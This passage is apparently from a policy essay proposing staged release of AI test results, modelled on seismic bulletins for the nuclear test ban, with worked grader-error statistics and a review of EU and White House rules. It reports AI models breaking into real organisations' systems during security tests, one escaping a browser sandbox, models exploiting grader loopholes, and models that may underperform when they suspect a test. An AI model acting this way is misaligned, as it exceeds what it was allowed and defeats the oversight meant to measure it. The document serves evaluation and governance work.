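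The SWE-Bench Pro audit also compared AI reviewers with people, though in finding faulty tasks rather than judging a model's behaviour. AI agents examined the same 286 tasks several times each, and a researcher made the final decision. This process marked 200 tasks as broken, while the engineers marked 249. The engineers did not clear any task that the agents had flagged, so the agents raised few false alarms, but they missed about a fifth of the broken tasks the engineers found. The agents and engineers agreed on the kind of flaw in 74% of cases. They differed most over tests that were too lenient, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%.

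Neither group looked at the 445 tasks that the first filter had passed. IDC analysts have a similar problem when they start from SEL3, but they also search for events it missed.

Anthropic faced this problem on a far larger scale in 2026. On 30 July it disclosed three incidents in which its models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but the testing partner's system was connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic found the incidents by having AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts. A person spending ten minutes on each transcript would have needed 23,500 hours, or about 12 working years.

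The search had left out a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company noticed the gap in August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, and then found a fourth incident, from January. It later scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million (nearly 2%) that the scan flagged.

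The wider search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is only partly reassuring, because a search that caught just half of all incidents would still find all four one time in 16. Kapoor and colleagues checked their AI reviewer by reading a sample of the transcripts it had flagged, which measures false alarms but not misses. To estimate the misses, someone has to read transcripts it did not flag.

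### Results that their authors later revised

Anthropic's July disclosure and its September follow-up amount to a first and second version of the same result, although nobody had set up a system for issuing results in versions. Several other AI test results from 2026 came out in stages.

In August, OpenAI announced that "preliminary evaluations" of its upcoming model Astra were strong enough that it could not rule out the "Critical" level, the highest in its rules on dangerous capabilities. A model reaches that level for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI had not finished testing, but it suspended internal work that lacked newly required security controls, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI’s Upcoming Astra Model Raises Autonomous Cyberattack Concerns*. In early September, OpenAI confirmed the rating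 and said Astra had found two unknown vulnerabilities by itself and broken out of a browser's protective sandbox, SecurityWeek reported.

OpenAI had worded the first announcement well, because "cannot rule out" would not have needed retracting even if later tests had put Astra at a lower level. Acting on the preliminary result also made sense by the reasoning that applies to a doubtful seismic event, since pausing some internal work for a few weeks does little harm compared with leaving such a model poorly secured.

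The most carefully documented case is METR's two reviews of Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would secretly sabotage people's work. METR reviewed the 11 February version of the report, then the revised 3 March version. It published both reviews on 12 March, each with an appendix listing the differences between them (METR, 2026). The February review drew partly on results from METR's own unreleased tests, which METR labelled as preliminary. By the March review, METR had a draft of Anthropic's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR promised a further review if the final public version of the report changed in ways that affected its opinion.

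The reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* are harder to classify. In the report, Anthropic argued that catastrophic risk from its models was low as of 15 July. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (20 October 2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight".

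A second review followed on 5 November, for which METR had much more private information. It dealt with a different section of the report, so it did not correct the October review. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also agreed that the risk had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The finding about the threshold is more important than the agreement about risk, and a reader who saw only that both reviews agreed with Anthropic would miss it.

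| First version | Later version | Interval | What the later version added |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR on the 11 February sabotage report | METR on the 3 March report | 20 days between the reports | A review of the revised text and a list of differences |
| Anthropic on three break-ins, 30 July | Anthropic, 9 September | 41 days | A fourth break-in and a much wider search |
| AISI on Claude Mythos 5, 4 August | Anthropic, 23 October | 80 days | A closer study of the nine transcripts |
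| OpenAI on Astra, August | OpenAI, early September | A few weeks | A confirmed rating and more test results |
| Anthropic's claim about risk as of 15 July | METR, 20 October and 5 November | 97 and 113 days | Outside opinions on two sections |

The first version stayed public in every case. Only METR's pair of sabotage reviews came with a list of changes, so for the others a reader has to compare the versions.

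The intervals vary because each organisation published when it was ready. In September, for instance, Anthropic said it planned to study the transcripts from AISI's tests but gave no date. The longest delays matter most because models change quickly. By the time METR reviewed the claim about July's models, Anthropic had released newer ones, and the review did not apply to them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* prints the dates of its assessment window, 16 February to 16 March, at the top, which makes this limit easy to see.

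The developer, Anthropic, also had some control over what the reviewers could publish. It could have blocked publication of the October review or removed any passage from it, though Jurkovic and colleagues report that it removed nothing and that their conclusions did not change. It could remove only non-public information from the November review, and METR could disclose whether any removal had affected its findings. No state has a comparable power over the IDC's bulletins, even for events on its own territory.

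## Whether AI test results could be released in the same stages

AISI, METR, OpenAI and Anthropic each published follow-up results in 2026 whenever they were ready. With a schedule like the IDC's, readers would know in advance which versions to expect, when they are due and how far to trust each one. The literature on verifying international AI agreements borrows much from nuclear arms control but seems to contain no proposal for such a schedule.

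### Staged testing without staged release

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) surveys proposals for international AI bodies modelled on anything from the UN's climate panel to arms control treaties. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes ten ways to check compliance and how other fields have used them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) starts from a framework used by the International Atomic Energy Agency and rates verification methods on criteria including false alarms, confidentiality, set-up speed and cost. These works are mostly about how an outsider could tell whether a state or company is keeping an agreement, not about how to publish results that are expected to be revised.

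*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) proposes three levels of verification: reviewing commitments, testing behaviour and running technical checks. The levels provide different kinds of evidence, whereas SEL1 and the REB are versions of the same result.

The closest idea to staged release concerns the order of testing. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) repeats advice from Barrett and colleagues (2024) that testers should run cheap, open benchmarks first. If a model's score suggests that it could do serious harm, experts should then probe it at length. A developer's safety policy quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) follows the same order. If preliminary tests "cannot rule out" a dangerous ability, the developer tests in depth, with better prompts, extra training and tools.

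OpenAI similarly combines automated tests with expert review. Its *Preparedness Framework* calls for automated evaluations that can keep up with its now more frequent model releases. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, experts also carry out "deep dives" to check that the automated tests measure the right things.

Under the advice from Barrett and colleagues, testing ends after a low score on the cheap benchmark, so no later test would catch an ability that the benchmark missed. The IDC would have the same problem if its analysts looked only at the events in SEL3. Barrett and colleagues also don't specify who sees the first score.

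*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty under which a treaty body would run the tests and could give member states a summary of the results. The draft mentions only one summary, without separate preliminary and confirmed versions. The three-tier scheme that follows is therefore new and untested, and its numbers are only starting points.

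### Three tiers for one test

| | Automatic score | Extended score | Confirmed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | All planned runs with a standard setup, and the automatic grader's marks | Fresh runs with new tasks, other scaffolds and more computing, aimed at what the automatic score flagged | Human readings of transcripts, and checks of the tasks and the test environment |
| Minimum evidence | 95% of planned runs finished | Success on two different tasks | Success on three different tasks, with two readers for each |
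| Label | Preliminary, no human review | Preliminary, wider testing | Confirmed for this test and setup |
| Recipients | The developer, the testers and government authorities | The same, plus testing institutes in other countries | The public, without dangerous details |
| Deadline | 24 hours after the last run | 7 days after the automatic score | 20 business days after the automatic score |
| IDC feature it copies | SEL1 | Requests to auxiliary stations, SEL2 and SEL3 | The LEB and the REB |

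Suppose a government institute runs a model once on each of 400 tasks. In half of them the model has to find a security flaw, and in the other half it has to exploit one. The automatic grader passes 60 runs in each half, or 30%. The next day, the institute sends out these counts, together with the setup and the number of runs that crashed. It does not say whether the model is dangerous, just as the IDC doesn't say whether an event was a bomb. The IDC's software starts on a block of recordings once 95% of it has arrived.

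The institute also uses the automatic score to decide what to test further. It needs a danger level, say 40%, and a lower alert level, say 25%. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes how developers already leave such a margin. They choose a test result that would show the model is still some distance from the danger level, and measure that distance in months or in "effective compute", computing power adjusted for better training methods. If the top of a score's 95% range reaches the alert level, the institute flags that group of tasks. For 60 passes in 200 runs, the range is 24% to 36%, so it flags both halves.

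It should flag odd failures too. A model that solves hard tasks but fails easy ones of the same kind may have refused them or run into a broken tool. NORSAR similarly found it suspicious that the station in Niger hadn't detected the event, since it should have.

For the extended score, testers try to elicit better performance from the model on the flagged tasks. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act, has a usable standard for how hard testers should try. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of that code requires elicitation at least as good as the relevant attackers could manage, using a setup that matches the tools the model will have in normal use.

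Rerunning only failed tasks can raise a model's score even when the elicitation is no better. If the model has a 30% chance of solving each task on any attempt, and testers rerun only the failures with the same setup, the share of tasks it has solved at least once rises to 30% + 0.3 × 70% = 51%. The extended score should therefore come only from fresh runs, with the old and new setups tested side by side on the same tasks. Testers should also rerun a random tenth of any tasks they did not flag, to estimate how many they should have flagged.

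Requiring two different tasks guards against a faulty grader. If a task has a loophole, a model that passes it ten times may have used the loophole every time. The REB's rule about stations has a similar purpose. The three tasks required for the confirmed score match the REB's three primary stations, but the number three isn't special.

People then read transcripts to produce the confirmed score. If the developer ran the tests itself, an outside institute can first repeat some of them to see whether it gets the same results, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests. The readers should also keep a wider list, modelled on the LEB, of successes that they consider genuine but that rest on only one or two tasks. A single success at an attack nobody thought possible should go on this list rather than be dropped for missing the threshold.

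Each new version of the results needs a list of what changed and why. The EU code already requires developers to include one, with a version number and a date, when they update the safety reports on their models. OpenAI keeps a dated list for GPT-6 Astra. On 22 September 2026, 19 days after the model's release, OpenAI (2026) recorded that it had updated some alignment tests and added the model's results on the updated tests in an appendix.

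The hardest part of the IDC's system to copy is its sharing of raw recordings with every state. Seismograms are harmless, but a transcript of an AI test may contain a working cyberattack. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) calls for verification methods that are "trusted, visible, and confidential", which are difficult to achieve together. In this scheme, government institutes could read full transcripts at a secure site, and the public would get counts and corrections. The public would have to trust those institutes more than governments have to trust the IDC, because governments can check the raw recordings themselves.

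### Correcting the score from 190 transcripts

The grader passed 120 of the 400 runs. Reviewers read all 120 and reject 30 because the model exploited a loophole or only appeared to solve the task, leaving 90 passes.

If they stopped there, the score would fall to 22.5% and would be too low, because the grader can also fail a run that deserved to pass. Reading all 280 failures would take too long, so the reviewers read a random sample of 70 and find that 7 should have passed. If the same tenth of all 280 should have passed, there are about 28 such runs. The corrected total is

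120 − 30 + 280 × (7/70) = 118.

The sample might have contained slightly more or fewer of these runs by chance. With *N* failures, a sample of *n* and a share *q* of wrongly failed runs in the sample, the standard error of the estimated number is

*N* × √[ *q*(1 − *q*)/*n* × (1 − *n*/*N*) ] = 280 × √[ 0.1 × 0.9/70 × 0.75 ] ≈ 8.7.

The factor is 0.75 because the reviewers have already read a quarter of the failures, so only the rest are uncertain. Multiplying 8.7 by 1.96 gives a 95% range of about 17 either way, or 101 to 135 passes.

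So the score moves only from 30% to 29.5%, although a quarter of the original passes were wrong, because the grader also missed an estimated 28 correct answers, nearly offsetting its 30 wrong passes. Its precision was 75% (90 of its 120 passes were right) and its recall was about 76% (it passed 90 of an estimated 118 correct answers).

The total score can stay the same while the scores for the two halves of the test change in ways that matter. Suppose both halves started at 30%, 25 of the 30 rejected passes were for exploiting flaws, and all 7 wrongly failed runs were for finding them. The exploitation score drops to 35 of 200, or 17.5%, which is below the alert level. With the 7 wrongly failed runs scaled up to 28, the flaw-finding score rises to 60 − 5 + 28 = 83 of 200, or 41.5%, just above the danger level. If half of the sampled failures came from each half of the test, the 95% range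 for the flaw-finding score is about 33% to 50%. The institute should then read the other 105 flaw-finding failures before it decides anything.

The range of 101 to 135 covers only these 400 runs. The model's success rate on similar tasks is less certain, because another 400 runs would produce a different number of passes. Including that uncertainty widens the range from 25–34% to about 23–36%. The calculation also assumes the reviewers are always right, which they won't be. If they had wrongly rejected a tenth of the valid passes, there would be 100 of those instead of 90, and the total would be about 128.

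Reading 190 transcripts is feasible but would take a lot of staff time. A transcript of the average length that Kapoor and colleagues recorded would take nearly six hours to read, so all 190 would take about 1,100 hours, or seven people for the 20 business days. Having a second person read each transcript would double the hours. These are probably overestimates, because readers could skip repeated text. AI reviewers could help by marking passages for people to read, as long as people also read some unmarked passages.

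### Leaks, pressure and early releases

An early score could leak and move a share price, or lead a government to rush out a bad rule. Even if testers restrict the score to 50 people, and each independently has a 2% chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Testers should therefore write up the automatic score as if it will become public.

OpenAI's cautiously worded announcement about Astra is a good model. The company published it on 7 August, the day after reaching its conclusion, according to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026). Everyone read it at the same time, so nobody could profit from seeing it first. But publishing every automatic score immediately would go too far, because newspapers will quote a percentage and leave out the label. A sensible rule would be to publish an automatic score early only if it has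 leaked or someone is already acting on it.

A developer who sees a preliminary score might also press the testers to change it. Some of its complaints will be correct, since it knows its model and may spot a bad setup, but it has no reason to report errors in its favour. In the example, a developer that wanted its model to look harmless could point out the 30 false passes and not mention the 28 false failures. The score would then be wrong, at 22.5%, even though each correction was right. The random sample of failures protects against this, and so does putting the automatic score on record before the developer can object to it.

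The EU code limits how long a developer can delay publication by outside evaluators who test a model already on the market. The limit is 30 business days after the developer learns of the findings, except in unusual cases, such as when publication would increase the risk. Staging could shorten the delay if the automatic score counts as "the findings", because the 30 days would then start on the first day and end two weeks after the confirmed score is due. If only the confirmed score counts, the developer could delay its publication by six weeks. A rule for staged results would have to specify which score starts the 30 days.

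A more serious objection is that a model may be on sale before the review ends, and the IDC's example offers little guidance on this. A late bulletin can't make an earthquake worse, because the earthquake is over before SEL1 appears, but a dangerous model can do harm every day it is available. If people can download the model, nobody can take it back. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), outside evaluators report that developers give them days rather than weeks for tests before release. A 20-day review would therefore often finish after the model's release.

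Even in the Astra case, outsiders had little time to examine the confirmed finding. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, 25 days after the preliminary finding, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the model's release two days later, on 3 September.

The scheme therefore needs a rule that the developer must treat a flag as correct until the confirmed score is out. OpenAI does this with alerts from the software that monitors its models during training and testing. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), staff should pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false.

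Such a rule would sometimes delay developers unnecessarily. If half of all flags turned out to be false and each review took four weeks, the unnecessary delay would average two weeks per flagged model. OpenAI accepted a similar delay in August. It paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run of that kind on hold, although an earlier security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face also contributed to that decision. Other developers would probably accept the rule only if the testers kept to their own deadline.

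### Faults that reading transcripts cannot repair

A model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. The EU code counts it as deception if a model detects an evaluation and deliberately underperforms, and requires developers to minimise that risk. Readers can mark the runs in which the model wrote that it suspected a test, but a model may suspect one without saying so. No reader can work out what the model would have done if it had not suspected a test.

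Suppose a search of the transcripts finds such remarks in 100 of the 400 runs, and the grader passed 20 of those (20%) and 100 of the other 300 (33%). The model may have held back, or the harder tasks may look more artificial. To help tell which, testers could rewrite the tasks from those 100 runs to look more realistic and run them again. They would learn little if the model recognised the rewritten tasks as tests too.

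States that hide a nuclear test pose a similar problem for the test-ban treaty. If a state weakens the signal by exploding the device in an underground cavity, analysts can't restore it, so the treaty also allows on-site inspections. The nearest equivalent for AI models is to watch what they do in real use. A confirmed score can only establish what the model did in the test, and it should be labelled that way.

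An ability that the test missed is even harder to find afterwards. IMS stations record whether or not anyone expects an event, so the CTBTO could go back to the signals of June 2020. A transcript contains only what the model did with the task it was given, so if no task involved attacking a power grid, rereading the transcripts won't show whether the model could do it.

Testers would need to keep the model itself to test it again when methods improve. The draft treaty on superintelligence gives the example of a new prompting method that makes an old model perform much better. According to ailabwatch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI regards the result of any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do.

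Reviewers can confirm a low score only for the setup that produced it, so the score should have an expiry date. Six months would fit the EU code, which generally requires developers to update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. The code also requires an update when better test methods suggest that the old assessment was wrong.

### Deadlines in the EU code of practice

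The EU code already has staged deadlines, but for accidents rather than tests. When a developer learns that its model was involved in a serious incident, it has to send a first report to the EU's AI Office within a fixed time:

| What the model led to | First report due |
|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model | 5 days |
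| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days |

While the incident is unresolved, an update is due at least every four weeks. The final report is due within 60 days after the incident is resolved. If a developer learned of a breach on 1 March 2027 and used all the time allowed, it would report on 6 March and send updates on 3 April, 1 May and 29 May. If it resolved the incident on 1 June, the final report would be due on 31 July, five months after it learned of the breach.

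Several details resemble the IDC's practice. The developer has to report as soon as it has reasonable grounds to suspect its model, a low threshold like that of the automatic lists. The first report covers what happened, who was harmed and what the developer is doing about it, while the analysis of the cause can wait for later reports. If information is missing, the developer has to record that. Under the code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, much as the IDC leaves judgements about an event to governments.

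The final deadline is weaker than the IDC's because it is counted from when the incident is resolved. An incident that takes two years to resolve would produce only updates during that time. The four-week updates are probably more useful than the final report. On that schedule, Anthropic's July 2026 disclosure of three break-ins would have needed an update by 27 August, 13 days before its follow-up appeared.

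The code sets out stages for testing more than for reporting the results. Developers run light, often automated tests at set points during development and test more deeply if the results call for it, but the code does not require them to send each light result to the AI Office as it comes in. The results go into a Model Report, normally due by the time the model goes on the market. A developer acting in good faith may send an interim version first and the full report up to 15 business days later. The interim version must explain why the developer considers the risks acceptable, but the detailed test results can be left for the full report. The AI Office might therefore receive them three weeks after the model's release, though the developer must finish the risk assessment before release.

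The full report has to include at least five randomly chosen transcripts or answers from each relevant test. Five is too few to check a grader. In the example of 400 runs, the grader misjudged 58, or about one in seven, and a random sample of five transcripts would miss all 58 about 46% of the time. The AI Office can ask for more transcripts and, given this error rate, should do so.

### The audits promised to the White House

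Six American companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have signed a voluntary accord with President Trump, agreeing to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

It isn't clear what they will audit, either. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord asks for internal controls on what models can do and how they behave, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls work, and a board committee to oversee it all. The White House's December statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, gives the auditor a broader task, "to monitor model safety".

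If the auditors keep to the accord's text, they will not produce confirmed scores themselves, but they could check whether a company's own testers produced them properly. This would mean checking that the testers sent out the automatic score on time, chose the sample of failures at random and gave a reason for every changed mark. The IDC's nearest equivalent is the independent spot check of the finished bulletin.

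If the auditors take on the broader task, they might read transcripts and confirm the scores themselves. Their independence would then matter much more, because the company pays them and their reports go to a committee of its board. Under the EU code, an evaluator counts as independent only if it does not depend financially on the developer. An audit firm that earned much of its income from one AI company would have trouble meeting that standard.

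The first dates leave little time for either task. The companies aim to have their board committees meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance. An auditor hired on 31 December would have 19 American working days before then, while the EU code considers 20 business days a suitable minimum for most single evaluations. The companies' minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January, so an auditor may have no settled standard to check against before the committees meet.

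The boards could still get a preliminary audit report in January, listing which controls exist and which nobody has tested yet. That would work as a first stage only if the companies set a date for the confirmed report, which the accord does not require them to do.
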